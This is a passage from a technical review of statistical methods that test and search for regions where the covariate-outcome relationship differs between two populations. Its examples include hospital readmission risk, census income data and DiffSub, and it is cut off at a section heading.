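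The model can put a change in the wrong place, though. If risk rises only for patients who are both old and frequent visitors, and the model has no term for this combination, the fit will spread the rise over other old patients and other frequent visitors. In the paper's simulations, a wrong choice of the function Λ did little harm, but that is a different error from leaving out a term.

### Testing one record at a time

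Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, test individual records. Their method asks whether a target patient's outcome would be unusual among similar source patients:

1. Split the source records into two parts and train a model on the first. Choose a score that measures how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction.
2. Take a target patient with covariates x and draw a random point near x. The bandwidth h controls how far away it tends to be.
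3. Weight each source record in the second part by its closeness to the random point.
4. Compute the weighted share of these records whose score is at least as high as the target patient's. This share, with a small random adjustment for the patient's own weight, is the p-value.

When the two populations are identical, the random point makes the weights exactly right. Among patients who could have produced that point, covariate values occur in proportion to their frequency in the source times their closeness to the point, and the weighted source records have the same distribution. The p-value is then below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, for any sample size. If only the covariate distribution differs, the type I error can exceed 5%, and the excess depends on how much the density ratio varies over a distance of about h.

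The bandwidth involves the same trade-off as before. As h shrinks to zero, the p-value turns into a random number that is valid but uninformative. As h grows, it turns into an ordinary conformal p-value, which compares the patient with all source patients equally. Wu and colleagues bound the error of the p-value, compared with its ideal value, by a multiple of

√(h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^d)),

where d is the number of covariates and β, at most 1, describes how smoothly the scores vary with them. With β = 1 and the best choice of h, halving this bound takes 8 times as many records for one covariate and about 4,000 times as many for ten.

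A small p-value indicates that a single outcome is unusual, but the relationship can change in a region without producing any unusual outcomes. A 30-day stay stands out if similar source patients all stayed three to seven days. But if 30% of similar source patients were readmitted, a readmitted target patient has a p-value of about 0.30, and one patient's outcome can't show that the risk rose to 0.40. To test for such a change, Wu and colleagues combine the p-values of all the target records, which gives another global test. Their other procedure flags unusual records while limiting the share of false flags, but they prove that it works only if the covariates have the same distribution in both populations.

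### One value, or all values at once

If an analyst tests 100 separate groups of patients at the 5% level and the relationship changed in none of them, about five of the tests will reject. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 99.4%. So even when each test has a type I error rate of 5%, a map of the rejections is likely to mark at least one group where the relationship did not change.

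Massiani and colleagues formalize this distinction using the covariate rejection region, the set of values at which a test rejects. Call this region C, and let N be the set of values where the relationship did not change. A pointwise guarantee says that

Pr(x ∈ C) ≤ α for each x in N.

A simultaneous guarantee says that

Pr(C contains any value in N) ≤ α.

With a simultaneous guarantee at the 5% level, there is a 95% chance that the relationship changed at *every* value in the region. An analyst can therefore look at the map before choosing which part to investigate. The guarantee also provides a global test, because if the relationship changed nowhere, the region is empty at least 95% of the time.

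Multiple-testing corrections can turn a finite list of pointwise tests into a simultaneous test, but a continuous covariate has infinitely many values. Massiani and colleagues therefore assume that the relationship is smooth, so its behavior at one value limits its behavior at nearby values.

Testing repeatedly over time raises a similar problem. A hospital that repeats a 5% test every month, as new records arrive, will eventually get a false rejection. One version of the method has a guarantee that holds at all sample sizes at once, so the hospital can test as often as it likes.

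### Comparing two bands

Their test compares the mean outcome in the two populations. Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the true means at x, and fit a regression to each population to get estimates f̂_P(x) and f̂_Q(x). Suppose each estimate comes with a band that contains the true mean at every covariate value simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α_P for the source and 1 − α_Q for the target. If B_P(x) and B_Q(x) are the half-widths of the bands, the test rejects wherever

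|f̂_P(x) − f̂_Q(x)| > B_P(x) + B_Q(x).

In other words, the test rejects at covariate values where the bands don't overlap. If f_P(x) = f_Q(x) and both bands are correct, each estimate is within its band's half-width of the common mean, so the estimates cannot differ by more than the sum of the half-widths. A false rejection therefore requires at least one band to be wrong somewhere, which has probability at most α_P + α_Q, whether or not the two samples are independent. With α_P = α_Q = 2.5%, the simultaneous type I error is at most 5%.

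For example, suppose that among 70-year-olds with many emergency visits, the estimated risk is 0.18 ± 0.05 at the source and 0.31 ± 0.06 at the target. The gap is 0.13 and the half-widths add up to 0.11, so the test rejects. If both bands contain the true risks, the risk is at least 0.02 higher at the target. At age 85, the estimates might be 0.25 ± 0.04 and 0.36 ± 0.09. The gap is now 0.11 and the half-widths add up to 0.13, so the test does not reject. The true change may be just as large at 85, but the target has fewer patients of that age, so its band is wider.

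Adding the half-widths is cautious because it allows for both estimates being off by their full half-widths in opposite directions. Ordinary margins of error for two independent estimates combine to √(0.05² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.08, which is less than the sum of 0.11. If both bands are correct, the test is certain to detect a change only where it exceeds twice the sum of the half-widths, or 0.22 for the 70-year-olds.

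The same approach can compare more than means. With both Y and Y² as outcomes, if each has the same mean in both populations, then Y has the same mean and variance in both. With a suitable kernel, the test can compare the whole distribution of Y.

### How to get a band that holds everywhere

Any regression method with such a band will do. Massiani and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which finds the function f that minimizes

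Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ·‖f‖².

The first term measures how badly f fits the outcomes. The second penalizes the norm ‖f‖, which is large for functions that vary sharply. The norm depends on the chosen kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two covariate values are.

The band's half-width is β·σ(x). The factor σ(x) depends on where the records are:

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_x,

where K holds the similarities between all pairs of records and k_x holds those between x and each record. If k(x, x) = 1, σ(x) is 1 far from all the data. If there are m records exactly at x and none elsewhere, it is √(λ/(m + λ)), which is 0.2 for 24 records and λ = 1.

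The factor β is the same at every x. For a single numerical outcome,

β = S + (ρ/√λ)·√(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)),

where S is an upper limit on the norm of the true function, ρ describes the size of the noise and δ is the chance that the band is wrong. Where a population has no nearby records, its estimate is near zero and its half-width is at least S. The band then covers every value that the assumption allows, so the test cannot reject there unless the other population's band is wrong.

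The theorem requires two main assumptions:

- The true mean, as a function of the covariates, has a norm of at most S. With the popular Gaussian kernel this allows only very smooth functions, so it rules out a risk that jumps at age 65. It also rules out the hidden codes behind the hardness theorem, since these make the outcome differ sharply between nearly identical patients.
- The noise is light-tailed, which means, roughly, that extreme outcomes are no more common than under a normal distribution. Yes/no outcomes always satisfy this, but hospital costs may not.

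However, the theorem assumes nothing about how the covariates are distributed, so there is no density ratio to estimate. One version also allows each new covariate value to depend on earlier results, so the records don't have to be independent.

The guaranteed band can be very wide. For 24 patients with identical covariates and a yes/no outcome, with S = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.025, the half-width is about 0.5, while the ordinary margin of error at this level is at most 0.23. A band of ±50 percentage points around a risk is nearly useless. S is also unknown, and the data cannot provide a safe upper limit for it, because a function can always vary sharply between the observed values.

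### The bootstrap used in practice

Massiani and colleagues therefore keep σ(x) from the theorem but replace β with a number estimated from the data. A 5% test works as follows.

1. Draw two new data sets from the source records, with replacement.
2. Fit a regression to each. At each of a chosen set of covariate values, divide the gap between the two fits by the sum of their σ(x), and record the largest result.
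3. Repeat this many times and take the 97.5th percentile of the recorded numbers as β_P.
4. Do the same with the target records to get β_Q.
5. Reject wherever the gap between the real fits exceeds β_P·σ_P(x) + β_Q·σ_Q(x).

Both data sets in the first step come from the same records, so any gap between them is noise. Recording the *largest* ratio is meant to make the band hold at all the chosen values at once.

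Massiani and colleagues call this procedure a heuristic, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it. One weakness is that the bootstrap doesn't measure the error that arises when smoothing distorts the two fits differently. The two resampled data sets have nearly the same covariate mix, so smoothing distorts both fits in nearly the same way, and most of the distortion cancels out of the gap. Two real hospitals can have quite different mixes, and smoothing then distorts their fits differently, as in the example with the age windows. The size of this error depends on how different the mixes are and how strongly the regression smooths.

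### Experiments

The first experiment has one covariate, which ranges from −1 to 1. Massiani and colleagues drew two random smooth functions as the true means and generated 25 noisy records from each. The bootstrapped bands were much narrower than the theoretical ones, so the test rejected at more covariate values. The true functions stayed inside the bootstrapped bands, although no theorem guarantees this.

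The next experiment compared the bootstrapped local test with the global test of Hu and Lei, using two covariates and 100 records per population. When the two functions were the same, the local test's type I error stayed at or below the chosen level. When they differed, its power increased with the size of the difference. The local test's error rates were similar to those of Hu and Lei's test, even though only Hu and Lei's test used the true noise distribution. This is encouraging for the bootstrap, since the local test could locate a change without losing much power here.

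The third experiment tested a change in a rarely sampled area. The two functions differed by a bump in the middle of a square and were practically the same elsewhere, and Massiani and colleagues varied the share of records that fell near the bump. When this share was low, the local test had more power than Hu and Lei's test, which was given the true densities this time. A global statistic averages over all the target records, so if the average rank in Hu and Lei's test falls from 0.50 to 0.30 in an area with 2% of the records, the overall average only falls to 0.496. The local test instead compares the two fits near the bump.

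This advantage holds only if the change is large compared with the noise. If 5% of 100 records lie near the bump, each fit relies on about five records there. Five patients could be enough to detect a large change in a precise measurement, but not a 10-point rise in the risk of readmission.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the shape of the rejection region. Massiani and colleagues counted a detection whenever the test rejected anywhere in the area where the functions differed, and they checked only the covariate values that occurred in the data. A test that rejected at one value in that area would therefore score the same as one that rejected across nearly all of it.

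In a fourth experiment, they monitored a simulated system whose next state depends on its current state. The test compared a reference set of 2,000 records with a sliding window of the latest 50. It detected a change in the system's dynamics quickly, often before the window contained only records from after the change. The system had up to 16 dimensions, the most in any of their examples, but the relationship was linear and the test used a kernel for linear functions. Even so, the change had to be larger for the test to detect it in higher dimensions. After the change, the system also moved into states that were rare in the reference data, where σ(x) is larger and detection is harder.

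These experiments use only synthetic data, and the ones with nonlinear relationships have only one or two covariates. Their true functions also come from the same function space that the regression uses, so the smoothness assumption holds by construction. Hospital records with dozens of covariates, some of them categorical, would be a much harder test.

### Methods that locate something else

Yan and colleagues took their local question partly from methods that compare two distributions without conditioning. Such a method, applied to the covariates and outcome together, finds places where the *joint* distribution differs, including places where only the covariate mix changed. In the hospital example, patients with many visits who were then readmitted make up 6% of patients over 65 at the source and 18% at the target, even when no risk has changed.

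Drift detection, which looks for changes in data that arrive over time, often has the same limitation. Massiani and colleagues note that it generally tests whether the distribution of the observations changed, without holding any covariates fixed. When such a method locates a drift, an analyst still needs to check whether the outcome behaves differently there or whether records there have just become more or less common.

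Nie and Nicolae (2022) isolate P(Y | X) in *Detection and Localization of Changes in Conditional Distributions*, but they look for the point in a sequence of records where it changed. Their method can help find *when* a hospital's patients began to respond differently, but not which patients did. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* presents a test of whether a treatment changes the distribution of outcomes given the covariates. The test has proven control of type I error and detects any fixed difference in large enough samples, but it tests all covariate values together.

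### A region without a description

The test of Massiani and colleagues gives a yes or no answer at any covariate value. With one or two covariates, an analyst can plot the answers and see the region where the test rejects. With thirty, the practical output is a list of patients at whose covariate values the test rejects. The region can have any shape and consist of several separate pieces, so it may have no short description.

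An analyst can try to summarize the list with a rule, but the guarantee covers only the values at which the test rejected. Suppose the rule "over 65 with many emergency visits" matches 200 patients and the test rejects for 150 of them. With the theoretical bands, a simultaneous guarantee covers those 150, even if the analyst chose the rule after seeing the list. The test did not reject for the other 50, either because the relationship is the same for them or because there were too few similar patients to detect a difference.

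## How do search methods produce a readable rule?

An analyst can search the data directly for a rule such as "over 65 with many emergency visits", instead of summarizing a finished map of test results. The search considers only regions with a short description and scores them by how much the relationship seems to differ there. Search methods lack the simultaneous guarantee of a local test, so any rule they return still needs checking.

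### A tree fitted to the disagreement between two models

WhyShift, a collection of tabular data sets that Liu and colleagues assembled to study shifts between populations, includes a simple search algorithm.

1. Train a domain classifier on the pooled records.
2. Use it to weight both samples to their shared distribution.
3. Fit one prediction model, f_P, to the weighted source records and another, f_Q, to the weighted target records.
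4. Pool the records, with weights that sum to one in each population, and fit a shallow decision tree h(x) that predicts |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|.
5. Choose a threshold b and return the leaves where h(x) ≥ b.

The path to each returned leaf is its rule. Suppose both models are perfect in the hospital example, and the risk for patients with many visits rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The models then disagree by 0.10 for these patients and by 0 for everyone else. The tree splits on the number of visits, and the method returns the rule "many visits" for any positive b up to 0.10.

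The tree in step 4 is an ordinary regression tree, which chooses each split to minimize the squared error of its predictions. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues explain why this suits the aim. A split divides the variance of the disagreement into a part within the two branches and a part between them, and the total is fixed. Minimizing the squared error minimizes the part within the branches, so it maximizes the part between them, which is

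w₁ · w₂ · (m₁ − m₂)².

w₁ and w₂ are each branch's share of the total record weight, and m₁ and m₂ are the average disagreements in each branch. The shares matter as well as the gap between m₁ and m₂. A 10-point disagreement that affects 36% of people gives 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.10² ≈ 0.0023, while a 30-point disagreement that affects 2% gives 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.30² ≈ 0.0018. So the tree splits off the larger group first, and it may reach its depth limit before it isolates the smaller one.

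Because the tree predicts an absolute difference, increases and decreases in risk can't cancel, but neither can estimation errors. Suppose the relationship is the same in both populations, and the errors of f_P and f_Q are independent and normal with standard deviations of 3 and 6 percentage points. The models then disagree by about 5 points on average. Where target records are scarce and the error of f_Q has a standard deviation of 12 points, they disagree by about 10. The tree can return that area as a region even though the relationship didn't change there.

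Liu and colleagues had a related problem. Boosted trees easily overfitted f_Q when the target sample was small, so they used a random forest instead. They also suggest a version without f_Q, in which h(x) predicts |Y − f_P(X)| for the target records. But this quantity is large wherever the outcome is hard to predict, even if nothing has changed. It averages 0.50 for patients whose risk is correctly predicted as 0.50, but only 0.46 for patients whose risk rose from 0.30 to 0.40.

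### California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues tried the algorithm on records from the American Community Survey, which is run by the US Census Bureau. They trained a classifier on 20,000 records from California to predict from nine covariates whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico, from which they had 4,000 records. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4% (81.4% to 71.8% in the published version of the paper), and the decomposition method of Cai and colleagues attributed 89% of the drop to an outcome-conditional shift. In the full data, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of Puerto Ricans. Predicting that no one in Puerto Rico earns more than $50,000 would therefore have been much more accurate than using the California model.

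They ran the search once with XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, and once with a neural network.

| Covariate | Rule with XGBoost | Rule with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Age | 31 or older | 39 or older |
| Weekly hours | 34.5 to 49.5 | More than 35.5 |
| Education | College or higher | College or higher |
| Occupation | Management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment | Any |

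Liu and colleagues summarize the result as college-educated people in business and educational roles, such as management. The summary leaves out that both rules apply only to women, and the neural network's rule has no condition on occupation. A 35-year-old woman with a degree who works 40 hours a week as a manager matches only the XGBoost rule, while a 45-year-old woman with a degree who works the same hours as a nurse matches only the neural network's rule.

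Both rules include college-educated women who work roughly full time, which suggests that this part doesn't depend on the type of model. But both searches used data from the same two places, so an unusual sample could have distorted both rules. Trees are also unstable. Because education and occupation are correlated, a small change in f_P or f_Q can determine which of them the tree splits on. The shared part of the rules is therefore more believable than the exact thresholds. The algorithm has no significance test, and Liu and colleagues describe the case study as a heuristic illustration. They then used the XGBoost rule to decide which additional data to collect.

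### Searching for the heaviest region

A regression tree tries to predict the disagreement well everywhere, even though the analyst only wants to know where it is largest. Malioutov, Dash and Wei (2023), in *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics*, search for that region directly. They give each record t a weight w_t and look for the rule R that maximizes

Σ w_t over the records in R, with at most K records in R.

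A rule sets lower or upper bounds on a few covariates. The weights can measure a single model's errors, among other things. If the weight is the difference between the predictions of two models, one trained on each population, the search has nearly the same input as WhyShift's tree, but without the shared distribution.

The size limit K is essential when the weights are absolute differences, because none is negative and without it the heaviest region is the entire data set. A limit is also important when weights can be negative. If they are pure noise around zero, the expected length of a covariate's heaviest interval is proportional to the number of records. Noise can therefore move the ends of the interval very far when the real change is modest.

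Malioutov and colleagues control the size of the region by subtracting a penalty δ from every weight. They show that δ = μ/2 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of an interval when the weights are normally distributed with mean μ inside it and mean zero outside. An analyst looking for a 10-point difference would subtract 5 points, so a record would count in favor of a region only if the models differ by more than 5 points on that record.

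An integer program can find the best rule exactly for up to a few thousand records and dozens of covariates. For larger data sets, Malioutov and colleagues use a greedy search. With one covariate, the search sorts the records by its value and goes through them once, keeping a running sum of their weights that restarts whenever it drops below zero. The stretch of records with the highest sum is the best interval. With many covariates, the search does this for each one, adds the covariate that increases the region's weight the most, and repeats until the rule has, for example, three or four covariates. This works with millions of records and thousands of covariates.

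They tested both searches on 1,500 simulated records with ten covariates, after raising the weights in a region that contained about 10% of the records. On average, the greedy search found regions with 8% less weight than the exact optimum. The best leaf of a regression tree had 21% less. This result also counts against WhyShift, which ends by fitting such a tree and selecting leaves.

A heavier region is not always closer to the true one, though. When Malioutov and colleagues raised the weights only slightly, the exact search found regions heavier than the true one by fitting noise. Maximizing the average weight instead of the sum made this problem worse. In one test, they raised the weights of the 163 records in the true region by 0.6. Maximizing the average returned only 79 records, with an average weight of 0.747, even though the search could have returned the whole true region.

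They also applied the greedy search to census data. They trained one logistic regression to predict high incomes in Massachusetts and another in Texas, then compared their predictions on other records from Texas. In a region with 13.7% of these records, the predicted probabilities differed by 17.2 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 overall. The rule for this region covers people with at most an associate degree who work 40 hours a week or more, mostly for private employers or for state or local government.

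The probability scale may explain part of this result. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 17 percentage points but a probability of 0.10 by only 8. If the two states differed by the same amount in log-odds for everyone, a search based on probabilities would still find a region, made up of people with middling chances of a high income.

To check whether a region could have arisen by chance, Malioutov and colleagues shuffle the weights among the records, repeat the search, and measure the weight of the best region. They also group similar records into clusters when calculating a region's t-statistic, because a model tends to make similar errors on similar records. On an electricity data set, clustering reduced the t-statistic from 32.7 to 9.9, still far above the shuffled results, 98% of which were between 3.0 and 6.0.

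However, the two models in this example were a logistic regression and a random forest trained on the *same* records, so they disagreed because they are different kinds of model, not because a relationship had changed between populations. A significant result from this test means that the disagreement is concentrated in a region, but it may come from the kinds of model used rather than from a difference between the populations.

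### Hundreds of populations with a few records each

WhyShift needs a separate model for each population, which is impossible when there are hundreds of populations with only a few records each. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*. They treat each doctor or judge as a population and look for the kinds of cases in which the decision depends most on who makes it. One of their data sets has 447 medical practices with about nine patients each.

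Their method divides the decision-makers into two groups, with G = 1 for one group and G = 0 for the other, and maximizes

E[(Y − E[Y | X]) · G | X in the region],

where Y is a yes/no decision. This is the expected conditional covariance between the decision and the group. The search alternates between the groups and the region.

1. Fit one model of the average decision to all records, and compute each record's residual.
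2. Start with all cases as the region.
3. Set G = 1 for each decision-maker whose residuals in the region add up to at least zero, and G = 0 for the rest.
4. Train a model, such as a decision tree, to predict the residual times G from the covariates.
5. Make the cases with the highest predictions the new region, keeping a fixed share β of all cases. Return to step 3 until the region stops changing.

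When there are only two populations and G = 1 marks the target, the objective is the average of π(x)·(1 − π(x))·d(x) over the region. The generalized covariance measure estimates the same average over the whole population, where positive and negative values of d(x) can cancel. Restricting the average to a region avoids much of this cancellation.

The method also requires mild overlap. Each type of case must have some chance of going to more than one decision-maker, but no decision-maker has to handle every type. If two judges hear only felonies and two others hear only misdemeanors, the method still picks up disagreement within each pair.

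Lim and colleagues tested the method on 4,550 real criminal cases with simulated decisions, so that the correct answer was known. Half of the simulated decision-makers followed a different policy in about a fifth of the cases. The method identified these cases well with anywhere from 2 to 87 decision-makers. Two other methods quickly got worse as the number of decision-makers grew and each had fewer cases. A method that added the decision-maker to the prediction model got worse in one of the test's two versions, and a neural network with a separate output for each decision-maker got worse in the other.

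They then studied which drug doctors prescribe first for type 2 diabetes, with 3,576 patients from 176 practices. They set β to 25%. The region they found has two parts:

- patients whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 71.5;
- patients with an eGFR above 98.5 and a creatinine level above 0.815.

The first part makes clinical sense because doctors have traditionally avoided giving metformin, the standard first drug, to patients with poor kidney function. Lim and colleagues found no obvious medical reason for the variation in the second part.

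On held-out patients, the region scored 0.092, while random sets of patients of the same size scored 0.051 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The random sets score well above zero partly because the method chooses the grouping after seeing the decisions, so it fits noise. Noise also produces higher scores for patients whose treatment is harder to predict, so some of the difference between the region and the random sets could appear even if every practice followed the same policy. Shuffling the practice labels among patients within the region would show how much of the difference could arise this way. Lim and colleagues warn of false discoveries and expect that real applications would need independent data to confirm a region.

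### Size times difference, minus a penalty

DiffSub is a method for two populations that scores a region by comparing the outcomes directly. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, define the score of a region s as

G(s) · E(s) − λ · C(s).

- G(s) measures size. It is the geometric mean of the region's shares of the two populations, raised to a power γ.
- E(s) is the divergence between the two populations' outcome distributions in the region. DiffSub uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are the same.
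- C(s) is the covariate dependence. Within each population, it measures how much the outcome distribution at single covariate values differs from the distribution in the region as a whole.

The search uses gradient descent, which requires a score that changes smoothly as the rule changes. DiffSub therefore replaces each condition a < x < b with a soft version,

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a)/t) + exp(−(b − x)/t)).

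Each condition's value is close to 1 well inside the interval, about 0.5 at its ends, and close to 0 far outside. A weighted harmonic mean combines these values, so one unmet condition makes the result small. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weights give 0.18. A condition drops out of the rule if its weight falls to zero. During training, t decreases from 0.2 to 0.05, which makes the conditions sharper.

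### What the penalty excludes

The penalty is meant to exclude regions where the pooled outcomes differ only because the covariate mix differs. Xu and Vreeken prove that when only the covariates shift, no region can have both zero covariate dependence and a positive divergence. But the penalty also excludes some regions where the relationship changed.

To see this, suppose both hospitals treat only patients over 65. The table uses λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the values Xu and Vreeken selected for their simulations. The first row is the earlier example in which only the mix of patients differs. In the other rows, half the patients at each hospital have many visits, and every patient's risk is 10 points higher at the target hospital.

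| Region | Risk at source (few, many visits) | Risk at target (few, many visits) | Divergence | Covariate dependence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, no change in risk | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.053 | −0.021 |
| All patients, risk up by 10 points | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.007 | 0.057 | −0.022 |
| Few visits only, risk up by 10 points | 0.10, – | 0.20, – | 0.010 | 0 | 0.009 |

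A real change that affects everyone gets almost the same score as a false gap. DiffSub would select the rule "few visits", and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the risk did not change for patients with many visits.

This happens because the penalty measures how much the *risk* varies within a region, but it should measure how much the *gap* between the populations varies. Any strong risk factor increases the covariate dependence, even if the gap is the same for everyone. Weighting both populations to the same covariate mix, as WhyShift does, would remove false gaps without this side effect.

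Xu and Vreeken's own simulations have this structure, with an outcome that varies with the covariates and a constant gap inside the true region. DiffSub still recovered the region more accurately than the other methods in all three settings: a randomized trial, an observational study, and a comparison of demographic groups. Standard subgroup discovery failed because it searches for people whose outcomes are unusual for the whole population. Trees designed for randomized trials did well in that setting but poorly in the observational study. The reverse was true of honest trees, which choose splits and estimate effects on separate data.

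The penalty did little harm in these simulations because the gap was so large. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 4, while the part of the outcome that depends on the covariates has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 when there are five covariates. DiffSub also worked well with no penalty and got worse when λ exceeded 0.5. In hospital data, where risk factors often matter much more than the choice of hospital, the penalty could have a larger effect on which region the search selects.

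Xu and Vreeken also compared male and female COVID-19 patients in the records of two New York hospitals. DiffSub found that men died substantially more often than women among patients with diabetes who were not Black and had neither hypertension nor cerebrovascular disease. Standard subgroup discovery found a different group, patients under 74 without coronary artery disease or cerebrovascular disease, whose death rate was low but differed little between the sexes. Earlier studies had also found higher COVID-19 mortality among diabetic men than among diabetic women. But a rule with four conditions chosen from many can easily fit noise, and Xu and Vreeken present DiffSub's rule as a hypothesis for further research.

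### Population in the place of treatment

If we call the source population "untreated" and the target population "treated", d(x) becomes the average difference in outcome between treated and untreated people with covariates x. Finding where the relationship changed is then the same statistical problem as finding who responds most to a treatment, so search methods developed for one problem can be used for the other.

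Xu and Vreeken tested DiffSub on IHDP, a standard benchmark for treatment effects. IHDP combines real covariates with simulated outcomes, so each person's true effect is known. The table shows the error of the estimated effects within the regions found.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| X-learner, a black-box method | 1.19 |
| DiffSub | 1.73 |
| Causal forest | 2.17 |
| Honest tree | 2.33 |
| DiffSub without the penalty | 3.77 |

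The penalty made a large difference here but not in the simulations. A likely reason is that the simulations measured whether DiffSub found the right region, while IHDP measures whether it estimates the right effect. DiffSub estimates the effect as the plain difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people in the region, which can be far off if the two groups have different covariates.

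The X-learner was the most accurate, but it doesn't produce a rule. DiffSub's rules had between two and seven conditions and differed in each of the ten versions of the data set. Each version has its own simulated outcomes, so the best region may also differ, and the variation in the rules doesn't show how stable they are.

The statistical parallel does not make d(x) a causal effect. In a randomized trial, a difference between the groups in a region fixed in advance reflects the treatment because patients are randomly assigned to receive it. Hospital patients are not assigned this way, so d(x) may reflect unrecorded differences between the two hospitals' patients even if the care is identical. Lim and colleagues therefore have to assume that nothing outside the recorded covariates influences both the choice of decision-maker and the decision.

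Xu and Vreeken make a similar assumption for observational data. They prove that if the covariates account for all confounding and C(s) is exactly zero, the region's outcome distributions are the ones that would result from assigning people to the two populations. In real data, C(s) will rarely be exactly zero, so the result holds at best approximately.

The population can also influence the covariates. Living in Puerto Rico may affect a person's education and occupation, and a comparison that holds these fixed leaves out any effect on income through them. The rule from the census example therefore doesn't show how much a Californian manager's income would change if she moved to Puerto Rico. It is also unclear what "assigning" someone to a population would mean when the populations are different years.

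With common support and enough data, an analyst can say that people with certain recorded covariates have a higher risk at the target than at the source, without knowing the cause. This purely predictive claim is usually enough to decide whether a model needs updating, but not whether the hospital should change its care.

### How small may a region be?

All of these searches must control region size, because small regions can show large differences by chance. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a single population. The goal is to find the region, subject to a minimum size, whose outcome distribution differs most from that of the whole population.

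Many methods, including DiffSub, combine a group's size and difference into one score. Multiplying a noisy estimate of the difference by the group's size also multiplies the noise. Yang and colleagues show that such scores can rank a group highly because of noise. They simulated one group with 8% of the population and a truly unusual outcome distribution, and another with 15% and an ordinary one. With 30 records from the unusual group, the product of size and estimated divergence ranked the ordinary group higher more than 20% of the time.

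Yang and colleagues therefore set the minimum size separately. For their theory, they assume that the covariate space consists of atoms, groups within which everyone has the same outcome distribution. Without a minimum size, there is always a single atom that is optimal, because a mixture of atoms can't deviate more than its most extreme member, and that atom may be tiny. With a minimum size, there is always an optimal region that consists of whole atoms plus at most part of one other atom.

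A single list of conditions can miss the best region. Suppose the largest changes affect patients with many emergency visits and patients over 85 with few such visits. Describing this region requires two rules joined by "or". DiffSub and heavy sets return one list of conditions at a time, so they would find only one of the groups or a broader region that dilutes the change. WhyShift can return several leaves of its tree, and the diabetes region of Lim and colleagues also has two parts.

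In practice, Yang and colleagues estimate the atoms with a decision tree and then choose among them with a greedy search. They compared this method with four others on 19 data sets, with minimum region sizes from 50 to 300 records. Their method found the region with the largest divergence on held-out data in 78 of 95 comparisons. Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the other methods did not optimize for a given minimum size and scored zero when their region was too small. Raising the minimum size can also lower the divergence of the best region. On a data set called House, it fell from 3.6 with a minimum of 50 records to 1.5 with a minimum of 300.

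These results do not carry over directly to two populations, because a mixture of groups can show a larger difference between the populations than any of its parts. In the hospital example, the pooled outcomes of patients over 65 differ even when neither of the two groups among them has changed. Weighting both populations to the same covariate mix first prevents this for the usual divergences, and the argument about atoms should then work again.

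The minimum size can come from practical considerations, such as the smallest group of patients for which a hospital would change its procedures, but Lim and colleagues choose it from the data. For each candidate size, they shuffle the decision-makers many times, rerun the search, and compute how often the shuffled data give a higher score than the real data. They then pick the size with the smallest p-value. In 30 simulated data sets, the sizes they picked were centered on the true size, which was 21% of cases. But the smallest of 11 p-values is not a valid p-value, so the region still needs a test on data not used in the search.

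## Is the region where a model gets worse the region where the relationship changed?

A hospital that already runs a model can see where the model's errors have gone up, but that region can be quite different from the one where the relationship between covariates and outcome changed.

Suppose a model predicts "yes" for a group of patients whose risk of readmission is 0.6. It is wrong for 40% of them. If their risk rises to 0.9 at the target, the model is wrong for only 10%. The relationship changed by 30 points, and the model got better. For yes/no predictions, the error rate at x changes by d(x) where the model predicts "no" and by −d(x) where it predicts "yes". For a predicted probability f(x) and squared error, the loss gap is

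(1 − 2f(x)) · d(x).

Where the model predicts 0.5, the gap is zero however much the risk changes.

Errors can also rise where the relationship stayed the same. In the original hospital example, a model that predicts "no" for all patients over 65 is wrong for 14% of them at the source and 22% at the target, even if no group's risk has changed. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) bounds this increase by how far the groups' shares move and how much their error rates differ. Here the share of patients with many visits rises by 0.4, and their error rate is 0.2 higher than that of other patients, which gives the 8-point increase (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08).

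*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about data that arrive over time. Many systems retrain a model when its error rises, but a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and vice versa.

### Splitting the rise in error

SHIFT, the testing procedure of Singh and colleagues, separates the two causes within a region. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss at x in the source and Z₁(x) its expected loss at x in the target. For any region A,

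E_Q[Z₁ | A] − E_P[Z₀ | A] = E_Q[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] + (E_Q[Z₀ | A] − E_P[Z₀ | A]).

The first term on the right is the outcome part, and the term in parentheses is the covariate part. This is the earlier split of a pooled gap, with the loss in place of the outcome. The two splits are identical for a model that always predicts "no". So if the risk for patients with many visits rises to 0.40, the outcome part is again 6 points and the covariate part is 8.

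SHIFT tests each part separately. The analyst first chooses the smallest region worth finding, ε, and the largest tolerable rise in loss, τ. The null hypothesis for the outcome part is

H₀: E_Q[Z₁ − Z₀ | A] ≤ τ for every region A that makes up more than ε of each population.

For their readmission data, Singh and colleagues set ε to 5% and τ to 2 percentage points.

This hypothesis is about whether the model got worse, so it allows any change that made the model better, such as the rise from 0.6 to 0.9. To find changes in risk, an analyst could use the outcome itself as the "loss". Then Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) is d(x), and the same procedure searches for regions where the risk rose by more than τ. A second run with the sign reversed would search for falls.

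### Choosing one region to test

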